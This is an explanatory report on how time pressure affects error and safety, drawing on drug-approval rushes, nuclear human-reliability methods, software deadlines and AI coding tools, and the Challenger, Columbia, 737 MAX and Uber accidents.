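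They also made a rough estimate of the harm. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and an ordinary drug collects about 1,200 reports, so a 20% increase means about 18,500 extra reports per year. In the American data, 7.6% of reports concern a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths per year. Other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. Even the low estimate counts every extra report of a death as a death caused by the rush, so it suggests that the harm could be large but isn't a reliable count of deaths.

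Faster approval may still help patients. Cohen and colleagues could not measure how many people a drug cured, and if regulators are usually too cautious, a laxer review could do more good than harm. But that would justify relaxing the standard all year, not just in the last weeks of December. And if a regulator would otherwise have approved the same drug in January with a better label, the rush got it to patients only a few weeks sooner.

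### How safety engineers put a number on time pressure

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations need to know how likely staff are to make a mistake in an emergency, but emergencies are too rare to measure this directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates it with a method called SPAR-H, which starts with a normal error rate and multiplies it by a number for each circumstance that makes mistakes more or less likely.

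*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives normal error rates of one in a hundred for diagnosing a problem and one in a thousand for carrying out an action, such as operating a switch. For a diagnosis, an NRC worksheet multiplies the rate by 10 if the time is barely adequate (under 20 minutes), leaves it unchanged if the time is normal (about 30 minutes), and multiplies it by 0.1 if there is more than an hour or by 0.01 if there is more than a day. If the time is inadequate, the method treats failure as certain. It also doubles the rate for high stress and multiplies it by five for extreme stress.

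Suppose an alarm sounds in a control room and the crew has to work out which pump has failed. Under the NRC's guide to the method, an analyst first classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, then multiplies a base error rate by factors for circumstances such as time and stress. With half an hour and normal stress, the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis is 1%. Barely enough time multiplies that by 10 and high stress by 2, which raises it to 20%. The analyst then considers whether an earlier mistake makes this one more likely. The table shows results for other combinations.

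| Time for the diagnosis | Normal stress | High stress | Extreme stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| About 30 minutes | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Over an hour | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Over a day | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Losing a third of the normal time makes errors ten times as common. Errors were also ten times as common for Wald's inspector when hurried, though the match is probably a coincidence.

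These numbers are less reliable than they look. Boring and Blackman traced most of them to an older method, whose tables include the chance of a wrong diagnosis within 20 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour or a day. Where the tables had no suitable figure, experts used their judgement. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, did not lower the estimated chance of error when people had more than half an hour. A 1999 revision added multipliers below 1, based on expert judgement with no direct link to data, so the bottom two rows of the table are the least reliable.

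Multiplying is also more a convenient assumption than a finding. People who are short of time usually feel stressed because of it, so including both may count the same problem twice. The method's documentation says the circumstances may overlap and may not multiply.

The NRC has since developed a method, IDHEAS-ECA, that draws on a wider range of evidence. According to the NRC's report on the data, this includes simulator sessions, laboratory experiments and operating records from nuclear and other industries, though some still comes from expert judgement. The NRC lists "time pressure and stress" as one of 20 influences on error, alongside fatigue, interruptions and how familiar the situation is. It also paid a government laboratory, PNNL, to examine the basis for converting these influences into error rates. After decades of work, engineers are confident that time pressure affects error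 rates but still unsure how to combine its effect with those of the other influences.

### When haste does the most harm

A deadline causes errors only if it leaves people less time than they would otherwise use. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a university dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes marking a term paper. Professors who usually spend 15 minutes would not be affected, but those who spend an hour would have to leave something out. Much of the time in a slow process is spent waiting, and a deadline can shorten the wait without making the work worse.

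Slack matters most when many tasks arrive together. In years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs by the end of November, they approved especially many in December, and those drugs had more reported adverse effects. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more. Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers were overloaded or embarrassed by a low total for the year, because regulators don't publish when they reject a drug.

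Time pressure also adds more errors to work that depends on judgement. In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, the multipliers were the same for diagnosis and action, but diagnosis started from an error rate ten times as high. Multiplying both rates by ten adds nine mistakes per hundred diagnoses and fewer than one per hundred actions. Carpenter and colleagues think the harm from deadlines occurs in the last stage of a drug review, when the FDA consults outside experts and decides how to warn doctors about risks. Nobody can reduce those discussions to a checklist, and they happen when the least time is left.

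People are more tempted to rush when the resulting harm appears late. When the FDA misses a deadline, everyone can see it at once, and the penalty follows quickly. Among the drugs in Downing's sample that had a safety problem, the first one came a median of 4.2 years after approval. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs, and it is hard to know whether another month of work would have caught the problem. An AI company that postpones a launch to finish its tests faces a similar imbalance, since customers notice the delay immediately but may never learn what the tests prevented.

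The same imbalance helps explain why rushed regulators approve more drugs, even though they could finish their reviews just as quickly by rejecting them. The FDA often cites the number of drugs it has approved when it asks Congress for money, and commentators use the same number to compare regulators. An official who rejects a dangerous drug gets little credit, because nobody sees the harm it would have done, while the company and sometimes patients complain straight away. Besides making decisions noisier, time pressure therefore seems to have pushed them towards approval, which looked more productive.

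Experience gives some protection against errors under stress. In the older tables behind SPAR-H, serious stress multiplies the error rate of skilled operators by five and that of novices by ten. These are engineers' estimates for control-room work, and the drug reviews suggest that the protection is limited, since highly trained FDA reviewers still seem to have made worse decisions near their deadlines. But newcomers brought in to meet a tight schedule will probably make more mistakes than the existing staff, even if they can be trained quickly.

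## Does faster software development produce worse software?

Software usually gets worse when managers simply hurry a team, but the fastest teams are often among the most reliable. Programmers can save time by automating their tests, releasing smaller changes or letting an AI system write the code, whereas a drug reviewer in a hurry mostly has to read or think less. AI tools speed up writing code more than checking it, so projects that adopt them tend to end up with more code that is harder to maintain.

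### People under deadlines

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Most of the high-quality studies found that pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. Among studies that measured results and tested them statistically, seven found that developers worked more efficiently under pressure, two found that they worked less efficiently, and two found that some pressure raised efficiency but too much lowered it. Nine found that quality fell. Three found that it rose, but none of those three had strong evidence.

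In these studies, schedule pressure usually came from someone underestimating the work and seldom from a competitor. The studies therefore show the effects of schedule pressure, whatever its cause.

Experiments show the trade-off most clearly. Mika Mäntylä and Juha Itkonen gave some software testers less time than others. Each hurried tester found fewer defects, but more per hour. Several hurried testers working separately could together have found about as many defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort, although somebody would have had to sort out the duplicates. But pressure doesn't always make people faster. In another experiment, people writing database queries took just as long under time pressure and got fewer of them right. The researchers thought the participants had no good way to speed up that kind of work.

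Haste seems to cause some kinds of defect more than others. A case study at a telecommunications company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for defects in algorithms, where the program calculates something wrongly or inefficiently, but only 17% for missing or wrong features. This fits the evidence from drug reviews that haste most harms work that depends on judgement. However, the exact percentages mean little, because the people assigning causes may find it convenient to blame deadlines.

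Haste can also become a habit. Leslie Perlow and colleagues observed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a company worth $125 million and then went bankrupt. Quick decisions helped it grow at first, and as it grew, it seemed to need even quicker ones. Eventually its managers ignored valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than about making good decisions. The study covers only one company, and many start-ups fail without rushing their decisions.

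### Do rushed projects take more work or less?

The experiments and company records in the review mostly show that people under pressure need fewer hours, but the models that managers use to plan projects tend to assume that they need more. Of the twelve reviewed models that include an assumption about how a compressed schedule affects total hours, eight assume that the hours rise, two that they fall, and two that they can do either.

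Studies can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether schedule pressure saves work if they count different hours. Suppose a program normally takes 1,000 hours. Under pressure, the developers skip 100 hours of testing and deliver it after 900, but then spend 200 hours fixing defects that the tests would have caught. Counting only the hours before delivery shows a saving of 100 hours, but including the repairs shows a loss of 100. Planning models also often assume that managers shorten a schedule by adding people, which adds hours of training and coordination, as Brooks warned.

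Another weakness of company records is that they usually measure pressure by comparing the agreed schedule with an estimate. If the estimate was too generous, the project looks pressured and then takes surprisingly little effort. Customers may also push hardest for early delivery when they can see that the job is easy.

In a 2009 study of 66 projects at one company, Ning Nan and Donald Harter looked for the point at which pressure stops helping. They defined schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time that the customer had negotiated away, so a team that expected to need ten months and got eight was under 20% pressure. They defined budget pressure the same way, using money instead of time. According to Kuutila and colleagues, budget pressure had a U-shaped effect, with project duration and hours worked first falling and then rising as pressure increased. Schedule pressure had no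 such turning point, and more of it went with shorter projects and fewer hours throughout. An earlier paper by Nan reported a U-shape for schedule pressure too, but it left out basic details such as the number of projects.

Managers therefore can't use this research to determine how much schedule pressure is safe. The projects studied may never have been under enough pressure to reach the turning point, and managers may reject the most unrealistic schedules before work begins.

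### Why developers hide shortcuts

Managers often don't know about the loss of quality, which makes it harder to deal with. In 2001 the management researcher Robert Austin used a formal model to explain why. Developers in the model care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. When a task turns out to be harder than expected, a developer can either admit they will be late or take a shortcut that nobody will notice for some time.

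In an invented example, a developer who is behind schedule can either take a shortcut or admit the delay. A developer who misses the deadline loses 10 points of reputation, multiplied by the share of colleagues who meet theirs. One who takes a shortcut loses 4 points, which cover both professional pride and the risk of discovery. If 90% of colleagues meet their deadlines, the developer would lose 9 points by being late, so he takes the shortcut. If deadlines are so tight that only 30% meet them, he would lose only 3 points, so he admits the delay.

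Austin concluded that adding slack to a schedule does not always protect quality, because fewer people then run late and those who do stand out more. Very tight deadlines can stop people taking shortcuts if missing them is acceptable. He recommended keeping these deadlines separate from the estimates managers use for planning.

This advice could easily backfire. In the example, if colleagues who are running late all hide their shortcuts, everyone appears to be on time and anyone who is honest loses the full 10 points. Managers would have to convince people that being late is normal before anyone dared to admit it. Making lateness acceptable is even harder once a company has promised customers or investors a launch date.

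### Fast teams with few failures

Some software projects have sped up without obvious harm. In 2011 Mozilla went from releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks. Foutse Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change. They found in 2012 that with the shorter cycle, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. The one bad sign was that crashes tended to happen sooner after people started the browser.

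More frequent releases don't necessarily leave less time for each piece of work. When releases are a year apart, a developer whose feature is nearly ready has a strong reason to rush it in. With a six-week cycle, the feature can wait for the next release without much delay. Each release also contains fewer changes, so it is easier to find the one that caused a problem. However, the shorter cycle did make testers' work more deadline-driven, according to a study cited by Kuutila and colleagues.

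Companies with disciplined methods also seem to cope better with schedule pressure. The Capability Maturity Model rates from 1 to 5 how well an organisation defines, measures and improves its software development. In projects at level 5, schedule pressure was associated with less effort and only slightly lower quality, and the difference in quality could easily be due to chance. At a company rated level 3 under a later version of the model, rushed projects did not have significantly more defects than others. Neither result proves that pressure did no harm, since a study can miss a moderate effect. These companies may also have refused the schedules that would have hurt them most.

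A 2000 study by Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter suggests how careful methods can save time. In 30 products from one firm, more mature methods took extra effort but led to fewer defects, which saved more time and effort than the methods had added. Software projects most often get delayed during testing, because a program full of defects can't pass its tests and has to go back for repairs.

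The best-known evidence that speed and quality go together comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals every year. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, draws on nearly 5,000 responses. DORA measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth", because two groups of teams, with nearly 40% of respondents between them, were better than average on both.

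That conclusion goes too far, because the survey compares different teams and does not measure what happens when a team has to hurry. The invented figures below show how both kinds of result can be true.

| | Releases per month | Share of releases that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, normal pace | 10 | 5% |
| Team A, hurried | 12 | 8% |
| Team B, normal pace | 2 | 15% |
| Team B, hurried | 3 | 20% |

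Suppose team A works faster than team B and is more reliable at any given pace, perhaps because it has better automated tests, but both teams become less reliable when their managers hurry them. A survey of such teams would show that faster teams have fewer failures, while an experiment with deadlines would show that hurrying a team causes more failures. Team B's manager would learn from the survey that the team could be both faster and more reliable, but could not achieve both by demanding earlier releases.

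### What happened when projects adopted an AI coding tool

AI tools now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Unlike a deadline, they speed up development by adding labour, without reducing the time available. A team could use them to work both faster and more carefully, but it may use them mainly to write more code.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when open-source projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can edit many files, run commands and test its own work. The study identified 806 projects with a Cursor settings file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and treated the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

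The researchers compared the projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it during the study. They matched projects by programming language, age and activity over the previous six months, because a project that is already growing quickly may be more likely to try a new tool. They then used the projects that had not adopted Cursor, or had not done so yet, to predict how each adopter would have developed without it. The estimated effect is the difference between this prediction and what happened. This is a version of the difference-in-differences method used in the research on protein structures.

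In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted, but this gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, the projects added about 29% more lines, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not rise significantly.

The decline in quality lasted longer. He et al. measured it with a program that checks code for possible bugs, security holes and bad coding habits without running it. The program's warnings rose by 30.3%, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 41.6%. Both increases were larger in projects where the people who used Cursor also did most of the work, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

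Most of the extra warnings came from there being more code. After accounting for project size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Cursor therefore seems to have produced much more code that was slightly more complex but had about as many warnings per line as before.

Producing more code can be a problem because people still have to check it. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 20 changes, or half an hour for each. If an AI tool triples the number of changes, the reviewer has only ten minutes for each, even though no deadline has moved. The time pressure has shifted from the person who writes the code to the person who checks it. Reviewers were short of time even before these tools existed. In one survey of 226 people about code reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common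 answer.

### How debt slows a project down

Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. At one telecommunications company, teams needed a company-wide solution to a technical problem, but none wanted to pay for it from its own budget, so at least 12 teams made the same cheap patch instead. Anyone who later wanted to change how the patch worked would have had to find and alter every copy.

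He and colleagues estimated how much such debt slowed the projects in their sample. Developers added about 0.7% fewer lines in the month after a project's complexity rose by 1%, and about 0.6% fewer in the month after warnings rose by 1%. By these estimates, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, and a 30.3% rise in warnings would reduce them by about 14%. The two effects overlap, so they should not be added together. The paper's text gives larger figures for doubling complexity or warnings, but its coefficients don't support them.

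Technical debt on this scale is serious, but it cannot explain why the whole gain in speed disappeared within two months. Code complexity would have had to rise by more than 300%, or warnings by nearly 500%, to cancel out the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried the tool enthusiastically, got frustrated when it struggled with harder tasks, and stopped using it. Projects stayed faster in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, but developers mostly do this when they are busy with a project, so the gain could partly reflect how active they were.

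Technical debt may also matter less as AI tools improve. The complexity score reflects how hard code is for a person to read, and an AI system that maintains its own code may not have trouble with the same things. Such measures may not suit code written by AI, as He and colleagues acknowledge. But complexity would still burden anyone who has to read the code to judge whether it is safe.

### Autonomous agents and the code they leave behind

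The Cursor study mostly covers tools that worked alongside a programmer. Later tools, called agents, can write a whole feature and submit it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the project. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses a similar method to study projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025.

The results depended on whether a project had used AI before. The table shows the average change after adoption.

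| | No earlier AI tool found (401 projects) | Earlier AI tool found (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects that were new to AI, developers were still adding at least 49% more lines of code than expected six months later. In projects that already had an AI assistant, the number of lines added rose slightly at first and then declined. Across both groups combined, warnings rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%.

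The second group gives weaker evidence than the first, in which speed and debt both rose. The second group is small, its rise in warnings could be chance, and its complexity was already higher than predicted two months before the projects first used an agent. Something else may have been changing in those projects, such as a major expansion that led the teams to try agents.

Neither study shows which lines an AI system wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 302,600 commits, drawn from 6,299 projects, that carried the name of one of five AI assistants. They ran checking programs on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it had introduced, then looked for those problems in the project's latest version.

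About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The rate ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but this is not a fair ranking because different assistants may get different kinds of work. About 89% of the problems were minor "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Another 6% were errors that could make the program fail, and 5% were possible security weaknesses.

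Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most problems fairly soon and that the rest tend to stay, although the tools also changed over that time. In one popular project, an AI assistant wrote code that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. Nobody fixed the error for 42 days.

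AI assistants also clean up code. The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (about 440,000 against 433,000). But they introduced more errors than they fixed, and about three security problems for every two they fixed. AI tools therefore seem better at tidying code than at predicting how it will behave.

Liu and colleagues had no comparable set of human commits, so their figures don't show whether people would have done better. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a more direct test. They will take problems that programmers solved before 2021, restore each project to its state before the solution, have AI agents solve the same problems, and compare the two sets of solutions. They have not yet published results.

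### Are developers faster with newer tools?

The AI tools in these three studies are out of date. The Cursor projects adopted Cursor before April 2025, and most of the agents arrived that spring and summer. Liu and colleagues studied the most recent data, with commits running until early 2026, but much stronger models have come out since then.

Results from the most rigorous test of speed have changed quickly. In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit whose staff later assessed Anthropic, paid experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

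METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new participants (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference to how long tasks took.

The real speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so their hours are hard to interpret. METR considers the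 experiment only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

Results from the tasks that remained in the experiment suggest this bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back the tasks with the greatest expected gains, including them would have raised the average.

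In a more recent METR survey of 349 technical workers, conducted in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. The gain in value may be smaller because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, and estimates of this kind were badly wrong in the first trial.

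Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The analysis did not measure how well the code worked.

Ordinary developers seem to have become less enthusiastic about AI. A survey by the software company Atlassian found that the share who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). The tools are unlikely to have got worse, so developers may now be counting the time they spend checking and correcting the output, or they may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

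### From warnings to failures in use

A warning is only a prediction that code may cause trouble. Some warnings flag things that do no harm to users, such as an unused variable, and a programmer's misunderstanding can bring down a service even when the code is tidy. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample of warnings by hand, about 14% of the reported problems were not real. A 30% rise in warnings could therefore come with a smaller or larger rise in failures.

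DORA's measure of instability is closer to what users experience because it counts releases that need immediate repair. In its 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less speed. In 2025, greater AI use was associated with more speed, but still with more instability. Both associations were small. Because the survey compares people at one point in time, it can't show whether AI caused the instability or whether teams with unstable software turned to AI for help.

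DORA offers a plausible explanation in a 2026 report on the financial returns from AI-assisted software development. According to *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, DORA says productivity often dips when a company first adopts AI, because staff have to learn new ways of working and check much more code, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. If this is right, the instability should shrink once a company expands its testing to handle the extra code.

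A blog post about the same report, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), gives some of the few available figures on failures in use. It reports that after companies adopted AI, the share of changes that failed rose from 5% to 6%, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and incidents per pull request rose by 242%. The first two figures are consistent if teams also released a third more changes, since the higher failure rate would then produce 60% more failures. But with that rise in incidents, incidents per pull request could rise by 242% only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half. The figures may come from different groups of companies, and the 242% is best ignored.

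Records from companies' testing systems also show more failures, though mostly before release. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that tests and releases code automatically, analysed 28 million runs of that service from September 2025. Average activity was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the typical team's rose by only 4%. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which sponsored the analysis, reports that the typical team did 15% more work on code in progress but 7% less on the main version, from which teams usually release. Nearly 30% of runs on the main version failed, the highest rate in five years.

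A failed run usually means that the tests caught a defect before it reached users, so these figures may reflect good checking as well as bad code. The figures also cover all of CircleCI's customers, whether or not they used AI, and both companies sell help with the problem they describe. Still, the figures are consistent with the other evidence that teams now write code faster than they can check it. A company can respond by expanding its testing, or by letting more unchecked code through when it faces a deadline or a close rival.

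## What happened to safety when engineering projects were rushed?

When engineers rush a spacecraft or an airliner, the first clear sign of trouble may be a crash, whereas a software company can often fix a bad release within days. People had weakened an important safety check before the fatal accidents in four well-known cases: the space shuttle Challenger, the space shuttle Columbia, Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, and an Uber self-driving car that killed someone. All four projects were under time or competitive pressure, but official investigators mostly treated that pressure as a background cause. Studies of many firms suggest that such pressure makes some industries more dangerous and leaves others about as safe as before.

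### Challenger

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and planned for 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that even nine had strained the system. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Challenger needed about 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles.

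The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Rubber stiffens when cold, so it fills a gap more slowly.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). One NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice. Another objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might delay the flight until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During it, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later they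 recommended launching.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it felt it had to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't.

The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than either side realised. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. According to the Presidential Commission, heat had damaged O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

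The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also blamed poor communication, because the officials who made the final decision had never heard about the engineers' objections. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch, and said only that the need to meet customers' dates "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Schedule pressure therefore probably contributed to the decision, but nobody showed that NASA would have delayed the launch without it.

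The pace of flights harmed NASA's ability to learn. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, and four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring damage in that shuttle's boosters.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. As Spaceflight Now reports, superheated air entered through the damaged area when the shuttle returned to Earth 16 days later.

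When the space shuttle Columbia was lost in February 2003, NASA was trying to meet a deadline for a different mission. It planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, to convince the White House and Congress that the over-budget station could keep to a schedule. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this meant ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers briefed the head of NASA every month on how many spare days remained in the schedule, and by December 2002 there were none. Headquarters also sent out a screensaver that counted down to the launch date.

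In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece of foam fell from the same part of the tank. NASA had classed every earlier known loss from that area as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, by a deadline that fell after the next flight. They then let the deadline move to after Columbia's flight too.

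NASA's safety office reassured managers that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on. The investigators found that it had come off on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, or about 10%. At that rate, there was a 65% chance of losing more foam on at least one of the next ten flights.

Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers decided not to get them. The engineers had to assess the damage with a model that earlier tests had validated only for debris of up to three cubic inches. They estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, wrote in an email that the argument for flying after October's foam loss "was lousy then and still is". But most of her questions were about what the new strike meant for the next launch.

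Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had put no undue pressure on staff to meet the Node 2 date. The workforce disagreed, and the Board believed the workforce. But it concluded only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the foam loss in October.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch and later wrote most of a chapter of the Columbia report, called what went wrong the normalisation of deviance. People see something the design does not allow, study it, and decide that it is tolerable. When nothing bad happens, they take this as evidence that they were right, and the next deviation has to be larger to worry them.

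The designers of the space shuttle's O-rings expected them not to erode. When some did, engineers calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but the manager in charge waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight.

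In December 1985, NASA asked Thiokol to clear problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked one of the engineers why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

Past success was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, thought that roughly one flight in a hundred would end in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number NASA had flown before Challenger's last, would be 79%. If the risk were only one in a thousand, the chance would be 98%. A run of 24 successes therefore barely distinguishes a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in a thousand.

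Vaughan thinks that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analysis, and that they did not knowingly gamble with lives. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes Vaughan's related idea of "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep people from learning what others know. If Vaughan is right, replacing reckless managers would not have solved the problem, because careful ones could have made the same decisions.

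Schedule pressure encourages normalisation because stopping to investigate makes deadlines harder to meet. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, the pressure to keep up the flight schedule made shuttle managers increasingly willing to accept parts that performed below specification. But normalisation can also happen without a tight deadline. Debris damaged more than 300 tiles on Columbia's first flight in 1981, and NASA kept accepting foam strikes in both busy and quiet years. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off another shuttle, Atlantis, which may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate lay under that tile. NASA treated this as a solved problem rather than a near-disaster.

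### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing came under pressure when its rival Airbus began selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. Boeing responded by updating the 737, a model that dates from 1967. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the company rushed the update, and Congressman Rick Larsen said that senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

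The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down again and again. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but left MCAS out of their manuals.

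Competition helps explain these choices. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the training was needed. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, should have caught the flaw. But it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and some of them did not tell the FAA about possible safety problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

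A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

Investigators differed in how much they said about competition. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists production pressure as a cause, along with bad design criteria and false assumptions about pilots. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The Indonesian accident investigators named nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the missing information and a badly calibrated part, but not rivalry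 with Airbus.

The two accounts are compatible, because Indonesian investigators were asking why the plane crashed and Congress wanted to know why Boeing had built it that way. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since Airbus was competing for the same customers and the A320neo had no comparable crashes.

### Uber's self-driving car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so she was then roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres.

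Uber's software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the only operator that night was looking at a phone.

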